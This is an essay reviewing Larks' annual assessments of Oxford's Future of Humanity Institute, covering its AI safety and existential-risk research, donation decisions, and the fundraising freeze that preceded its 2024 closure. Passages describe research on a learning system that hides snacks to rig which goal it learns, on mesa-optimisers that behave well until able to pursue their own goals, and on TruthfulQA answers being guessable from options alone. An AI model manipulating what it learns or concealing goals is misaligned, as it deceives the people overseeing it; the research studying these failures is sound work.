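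The risk has to fall towards zero for humanity to have any chance of surviving indefinitely. A hypothetical constant risk of 1% per century would leave about a 37% chance of surviving 100 centuries, but only about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. If the risk does eventually fall far enough, faster growth is safer in the model, because society spends fewer years in the dangerous period. If it never does, extinction comes eventually whatever the growth rate. Larks liked these results. However, faster growth only helps if danger builds up with time. If each new invention carries the same risk however quickly it arrives, reaching the same inventions sooner doesn't reduce the total risk.

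Larks also recommended Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, a very long report that Larks struggled to summarise. Drexler expected people to build advanced AI as many separate services, each for a limited task, before they built general-purpose agents. The services could help control any agents that came later. Larks agreed that many specialised systems already existed, but pointed out that some teams were working directly on general AI, and that in machine learning a single system that does everything often ends up beating one with a hand-made structure.

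Larks was more critical of an experiment by Zachary Kenton, FHI's Owain Evans and others on whether AI systems avoid catastrophes in new environments. In one test, a game character had to avoid lava on new levels. Larks didn't see how this captured the danger of new environments, since the lava was the same in training and testing. It seemed to Larks that the results were poor because the penalty for touching the lava was only −1.

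OATML (2019), the Oxford machine-learning group behind the experiment, had a different explanation for one of its results. Averaging the decisions of five trained systems reduced catastrophes in a simple grid world but not in the lava game. A jump in that game can take about five steps to land, and the character cannot change course in the air. Averaging can make successive actions inconsistent, which raises the chance of a bad jump. This explains why averaging did not help in the lava game, but it does not address Larks' complaint about the penalty. OATML did find that disagreement among the five systems helped to predict a catastrophe a few steps ahead, so it could be used as a signal for a human to step in.

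### Short of people more than money

FHI did not reply to Larks' emails about donations in either year, so Larks had to judge its need for money from outside evidence. The most important evidence was a new grant from Open Philanthropy, which Larks reported as $13.4 million over three years, largely but not only for AI safety research. That comes to about $4.5 million a year, more than three times what FHI had spent in 2016 and about 50% more than the roughly $3 million CHAI planned to spend in 2019. Larks complained that Open Philanthropy had published even less explanation than for its previous grant, which left other donors with little information.

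In both reviews Larks wrote that FHI seemed limited more by talent than by money. If an institute cannot find enough people it wants to hire, an extra donation will go unspent. Larks suggested in 2018 that readers might do more good by working there. But Larks offered little evidence of a talent shortage besides the grant and FHI's silence, and a busy institute may ignore a donor's emails for many reasons. Larks admitted that the phrase itself had problems. One is that money and talent are hard to separate, since an employer can sometimes find more good candidates by paying better.

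University rules also affected what a donation could buy. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supported FHI and similar groups, existed partly to help with things that are difficult to do inside a university, such as hiring engineers and assistants. In 2019 the charity told Larks that it was not looking for public donations, so donors had little reason to try to help FHI through it.

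### The cost of pre-funding

In 2018 Larks learned of a further obstacle from the Global Priorities Institute, another Oxford group, which does philosophical research on how to do the most good. Oxford apparently required the institute to have the money for a researcher's whole contract, usually four or five years, before hiring anyone. Larks took this requirement, known as pre-funding, to apply to FHI as well.

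Suppose, for example, that a researcher costs £80,000 a year and the contract lasts three years. An independent charity could hire this person with £80,000 and raise the rest later, but an Oxford institute would need all £240,000 on the first day. A donor with £80,000 would have to wait for others to give the remaining £160,000, which would then sit unused for the first year after the hire.

Larks concluded that pre-funding significantly increased the effective cost of research at Oxford. In the example, the three years of work cost £240,000 with or without pre-funding, so the increase comes from the delay and from losing the chance to stop paying if the work turns out badly. A secure contract may attract better researchers, but Larks did not count this in FHI's favour.

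Pre-funding also makes reserves hard to interpret, because money set aside for existing contracts can look like spare cash. When Larks asked about finances in 2019, the Global Priorities Institute replied that runway was not really a meaningful idea for a group in its position. The same was probably true of FHI, so a runway figure might not have shown how much it needed donations.

### The donations

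Larks again encoded the donation decisions in rot13. In 2018 Larks praised FHI's very high-quality research and well-qualified researchers, but counted the cost of pre-funding researchers against it, while conceding that hiring in the Bay Area was also expensive. Larks donated to CHAI, which seemed to have more room for funding, and to GCRI, and planned to start rewarding individual researchers for useful work they had already done. Larks gave nothing to MIRI, mainly because it had decided to keep most of its research secret.

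The quality of the papers does not explain why Larks preferred CHAI to FHI that year. Larks called two FHI papers excellent but none of CHAI's, though the quality and volume of CHAI's work impressed Larks overall. CHAI did not seem short of money either, since it had about two years' expenses in reserve, twice what Larks then considered enough. But CHAI had shared detailed accounts and FHI had shared none, so Larks knew the size of CHAI's surplus but not of FHI's. The new grant gave Larks reason to suspect that FHI's was larger, but Larks could not show it.

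In 2019 Larks credited FHI with consistently producing some of the highest-quality research but was "not convinced they have a high need for additional funding". Larks planned to donate to CHAI and to Ought, a San Francisco group that tested ways of breaking hard questions into easier ones. Ought had only about eight months of funding left, and it gave small donors a way to support technical safety research. Larks also planned to donate to GCRI again, even though its output had fallen, and for the first time to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to small projects that most donors would never hear about.

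## 2020 and 2021: research praised, finances closed to view

Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk for general readers, came out in March 2020. Larks thought it had probably replaced an earlier collection edited by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković as the best book on the subject. Ord considered AI the largest risk, at about 10% over the next century. Larks liked the section on AI and was pleasantly surprised to learn that some form of screening for dangerous compounds already covered 80% of DNA synthesis.

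The discussion of how risks combine was new to Larks. If humanity faces two independent risks of 10% each, the total risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%, and removing one cuts it to 10%. But if the two disasters would always happen together, the total is only 10%, and removing one doesn't reduce it. Anyone deciding which risk to work on therefore needs some idea of how the risks are correlated.

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman asked what people would owe to computer programs with moral standing. Such minds could be very numerous, run very fast, or get far more happiness than a human from the same resources. The philosopher Robert Nozick called a being of the last kind a utility monster. If resources should go wherever they do the most good, people might have to give up everything and starve. Larks had raised this problem in earlier reviews and did not think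 it was new, but expected the paper to become the standard reference. Larks also liked its survey of how the problem comes up under many ethical views, and its discussion of democracy. If every digital mind had a vote, a group that copied itself fast enough could outvote everyone else.

FHI researchers also returned to the question of why we see no signs of aliens. Andrew Snyder-Beattie and others estimated how hard it is for intelligent life to evolve. People can only find themselves on a planet where every necessary step happened in time, so the fact that these steps happened on Earth is only weak evidence that they are easy. The researchers instead looked at when the steps happened, such as the appearance of complex cells, and concluded that intelligent life is probably rare. This supports the simplest alternative to the 2017 idea that aliens are sleeping. Larks noted that earlier work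 had reached a similar conclusion.

In a 2021 paper, David Manheim and Anders Sandberg argued that physical limits such as the speed of light mean humanity can only ever create a finite amount of value. Larks thought their argument was much better than the usual ones about limits to growth. Larks' one objection concerned their claim that one cannot assign a probability too low for any evidence to overcome. Larks did not understand why they thought this.

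### Learning a goal while pursuing it

The most substantial FHI work on value learning in 2020 was *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, by Stuart Armstrong and three co-authors, some of them at DeepMind. They studied systems that act on what people want while still learning it.

Suppose a household robot can earn 10 points for making dinner or 2 points for cleaning, depending on which its owner asks for. If both answers are equally likely, the robot expects

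0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 points.

Suppose the robot can hide the snacks, losing 1 point, so that the owner is certain to be hungry and ask for dinner. The robot then gets 10 − 1 = 9 points, so it hides them. An owner who wanted dinner anyway is worse off by a point, and an owner who would have wanted a clean house doesn't get one. The paper includes cases like this, in which a system gives up reward with certainty to influence what it learns.

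Armstrong and his co-authors defined two properties that would prevent this. A learning process is unriggable if nothing the system does can change, on average, which goal it ends up with. It is uninfluenceable if the system is learning about facts that are already settled. They proved that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and that the reverse holds if the range of possible environments is wide enough. Larks summarised the two properties as broadly the same. One possible remedy is to reward the robot according to what the owner *would* have said if the robot had not interfered, which is the same idea used in the concert robot example. Larks found the long example at the end of the paper a little hard to follow.

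### Why a curious system falls into every trap

FHI's Michael Cohen worked with Marcus Hutter of DeepMind on a more basic problem with learning by trial and error. *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* considers a system that is guaranteed to find the best strategy eventually, whatever world it is in. Such a system has to keep exploring and can never permanently rule out an option, because in some possible world that option leads to the best results. If the world contains a trap, meaning an action that does permanent damage, the system will eventually trigger it with probability 1, unless the trap stops working after some finite time.

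For example, if a system tries a fatal action only once in a thousand steps on average, the chance that it gets through 10,000 steps without trying it is 0.999<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 0.005%. Exploring more slowly delays the disaster, but a system that slows down too much loses its guarantee of finding the best strategy.

Larks thought this was clearly important, since nobody wants an AI system that is certain to destroy humanity while searching for the best strategy. The result applies only to systems guaranteed to find that strategy, so designers can avoid it by settling for a weaker guarantee. Larks concluded that a system would need a mentor to keep it away from traps before it knew where they were, much as the human overseers did in *Trial without Error*.

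Cohen and Hutter proposed such a system in a second paper, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. The system compares how well it would do in the worst case with how well it expects its mentor to do, and hands control to the mentor more often when the gap is large. Larks worried that the system might end up doing nothing and lose to a less cautious competitor.

### Copying a teacher safely

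Larks gave the warmest praise of 2021 to the next step in this work, *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, by Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda. Their system tries to imitate a human teacher and learns while acting, with no separate training period. It keeps a list of the most plausible models of the teacher, and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Those probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks the teacher what to do.

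Suppose it has two plausible models and two possible actions:

| | Go left | Go right |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Model B | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Lowest probability | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The system goes left 40% of the time, goes right 40% of the time, and asks for help the remaining 20%. If it later rules out model B, the lowest probabilities become 0.6 and 0.4, which add up to 1, and it no longer needs to ask.

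If model A is correct, the system never chooses an action by itself more often than the teacher would, though the teacher's answers can raise the total a little. In the example, the teacher alone would go right 40% of the time. The system also goes right by itself 40% of the time, and the teacher tells it to go right another 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%, for a total of 48%. An action the teacher would never take has a lowest probability of zero, so it never happens. Over many steps the small excesses could add up, but Cohen and his co-authors proved that requests for help become rare, and that events very unlikely with the teacher in charge remain unlikely with the system in charge.

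Larks called the paper excellent but had two doubts. Narrowing down the models might be very slow, which would require the teacher to answer many questions. The proofs also assume that the correct model is on the list from the start, which was not clear to Larks. The second doubt is more serious, because if every model on the list overestimates how often the teacher does something dangerous, taking the lowest figure may not help.

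Larks also complained that the paper never uses the word "mesa". Some researchers fear that training could produce a mesa-optimiser, a program inside the AI system that has its own goals and behaves well until it gets a chance to act on them. Such a program could pass for a good model of the teacher for years and then suddenly recommend something harmful. Taking the lowest probability protects against this, because the correct model would still give the harmful action a low probability. A forum post about the paper explained the connection clearly. Larks thought that omitting the term from the paper made it much harder to see why the work mattered, and suspected that academic reviewers were to blame.

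### Truthful machines

One proposed way to get true answers from AI systems cleverer than their users is to have two of them debate in front of a human judge. Vojtěch Kovařík and Ryan Carey analysed when this favours the truth, in a paper from the end of 2019 that Larks reviewed a year late. Larks was most interested in their finding about debate length. In one broad class of debates, the truth wins if there is time to set out the whole argument, but with even one step fewer, the judge's error can be arbitrarily large. Kovařík and Carey also identified narrower classes that work much better.

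In 2021 Owain Evans, with Stephanie Lin and Jacob Hilton, published *TruthfulQA*, a test of whether language models repeat popular misconceptions. It has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and finance. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful. Larks explained that the models had learned to copy what people write, so the more advanced ones were better at copying people's mistakes. Larks was also interested in using the language model GPT-3 to grade answers. One of the authors replied that humans had graded all the reported results, but that GPT-3 could be a fairly reliable substitute under certain conditions.

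Those scores are now of historical interest because they come from models trained mainly to predict text. Developers have since added training on human feedback, a method that the former FHI researcher Jan Leike helped to create. According to Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, major developers were still using the test after FHI had closed. But in 2025 Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that a few simple rules could pick the right answer to about 80% of the multiple-choice questions from the answer options alone, so a high score on that version is weak evidence of truthfulness. The test's creators responded with a new version.

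Evans was also the lead author of *Truthful AI*, a long paper on what standards such systems should meet. It proposed that they avoid negligent falsehoods, a standard that is easier to check than sincerity. Larks was not convinced that this would differ much in practice from letting the dominant ideology censor its rivals. Larks gave the example of technology platforms that suppressed claims about covid for contradicting official advice, even though the advice was frequently wrong.

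### Counting citations

In 2020 Larks added citation counts as a measure of influence. They came from Riedel and Deibel, who had compiled a database of AI safety research, partly to help donors, and counted citations of about 360 papers and other works that safety organisations had produced since 2016. Larks reported that FHI had by far the most citations for "meta" safety work and a respectable number for technical work. GCRI and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) came second and third for meta work, and CHAI and MIRI came second and third for technical work.

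The meta category includes governance, policy and forecasting, so FHI's first place does not show how influential its non-governance research was. Its governance programme was large and may account for much of the total. Riedel and Deibel also warned that citations measure, at best, how much people discuss a paper. They divided the credit for joint papers equally between organisations, whereas Larks assigned it mainly by first author, so the two methods could rank an institute that often collaborates differently. The count was also not entirely independent of the reviews, because Larks gave feedback on the database and Jess Riedel commented on Larks' drafts.

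### What Larks could find out about money

In December 2020 Larks wrote that FHI had not replied to emails about donations and, as before, seemed to be more short of people than of money. On 26 December, after the review came out, Larks added a note that FHI had since said it could not share the financial information Larks had asked for but would still appreciate donations.

CHAI and CSER were also university groups, and both gave Larks figures for their spending that year. CHAI had about 1.8 years of reserves. Larks had no similar figures for FHI, and being part of a university does not explain their absence. FHI welcomed donations, but that did not help donors judge how much good their money would do.

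In 2021 Larks reported that the university had apparently banned FHI from fundraising, for reasons Larks did not know, and that FHI therefore could not share financial information. FHI apparently had enough money to last until the new year, when it expected to start fundraising again. Larks guessed that FHI's budget was relatively large, but wrote that the lack of disclosure "makes due diligence of them very difficult". FHI also did not tell Larks who had joined or left, although the governance group had publicly become a separate organisation that year.

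### The last two donation decisions

In 2020 Larks listed FHI, DeepMind and OpenAI among the organisations that did much of the best work but did not seem likely to benefit from extra funding. Larks planned a significant donation to CHAI, which seemed to have the strongest case for more money among the groups doing first-class technical research. Larks also planned to give to the Long-Term Future Fund again, and probably to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which would indirectly support FHI.

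Grouping FHI with DeepMind and OpenAI was a little unfair, given the evidence Larks had then. The two AI companies had commercial funding, while FHI depended on grants and had not disclosed its reserves.

In 2021 Larks donated only to the Long-Term Future Fund and, because of the undisclosed conflicts of interest, told readers not to treat this as a recommendation. Larks explained, without naming FHI, that many of the organisations doing the best research were companies or already had strong funding, and that others did not disclose enough to be evaluated. FHI was clearly in the last group, and may also have had strong funding.

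That year Larks also asked organisations which other group they would most like to see funded. The Long-Term Future Fund won easily, and vague answers such as "fund something that seems underfunded" came a distant second. Larks did not mention FHI here either, but reported only these two results, so FHI's absence is not evidence that other organisations thought badly of it.

Larks ended the 2021 review by looking for a research assistant for the next one, because gathering scattered information was taking up a growing share of the time available for analysis. No review followed in 2022, and the 2021 review remained Larks' last verdict on FHI.

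### What was happening at Oxford

In a closing statement in 2024, the Future of Humanity Institute said that Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, of which it was part, had imposed a freeze on fundraising and hiring starting in 2020. Ough dates the hiring freeze to late that year. The freeze had therefore probably begun by the time Larks wrote in December 2020 that FHI was short of people, which would have prevented FHI from hiring more researchers however many good ones applied.

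Larks' earlier diagnosis looks better. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalled that FHI had attracted plenty of applicants but often found their interests too narrow. He also wrote that much of Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant was never spent, first because the faculty had too few administrators to handle the hiring and then because of the freezes. He put the grant at £13.3 million, about $17 million at the time, so it was probably larger than the $13.4 million Larks had reported. An extra donation to FHI's general budget would have added to money it was already struggling to spend.

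FHI sometimes could not even accept money for a particular project. Jan Kulveit, who worked there from 2018 to 2023, told Ough he had wanted to expand a covid forecasting project to the whole world. A philanthropic funder offered to pay for the expansion, but it never happened. Getting the grant through the university would have been too difficult, partly because the money was for outside software engineers.

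FHI's staff blamed the faculty. Sandberg described a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", whose rigid rules and slow decisions did not suit a fast-moving institute. He said one small grant took 308 emails to reach FHI's account, even though both the funder and the university had approved it. Every former employee who spoke to Ough believed that the freezes and other measures were meant to throttle their work.

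The faculty's side is harder to establish. Chris Timpson, who became its chair in 2018, declined to comment to Ough, and the university answered detailed questions with the general statement it had already issued. In that statement, quoted in the forum thread *FHI Future of Humanity Institute has shut down 2005 2024*, the university called the closure a "difficult decision" and thanked the researchers, but gave no reason. Ough did hear many small complaints about FHI, such as that staff travelled without risk assessments and that the faculty had to pay for a SIM card FHI had forgotten to cancel. The faculty wanted papers in prestigious philosophy journals, while FHI wanted ideas that could improve the world and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers.

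Some of the criticism came from within FHI. Sandberg admitted that it had put too little effort into university politics, had made serious missteps in communicating with other parts of Oxford, and had kept an informal structure for too long as it grew. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had led its programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021, one of the departures that FHI did not tell Larks about. In a letter to Bostrom, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticised his delegation and communication, and wrote that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, and Bostrom told Ough that it had set FHI back administratively by about a year.

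These accounts come mostly from people who worked at FHI, and they explain why relations were bad better than why the faculty froze fundraising in particular. Sandberg does not mention fundraising resuming. FHI lost most of its lead researchers and junior staff over the next few years, and in late 2023 the faculty announced it would not renew the contracts of those who remained. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.
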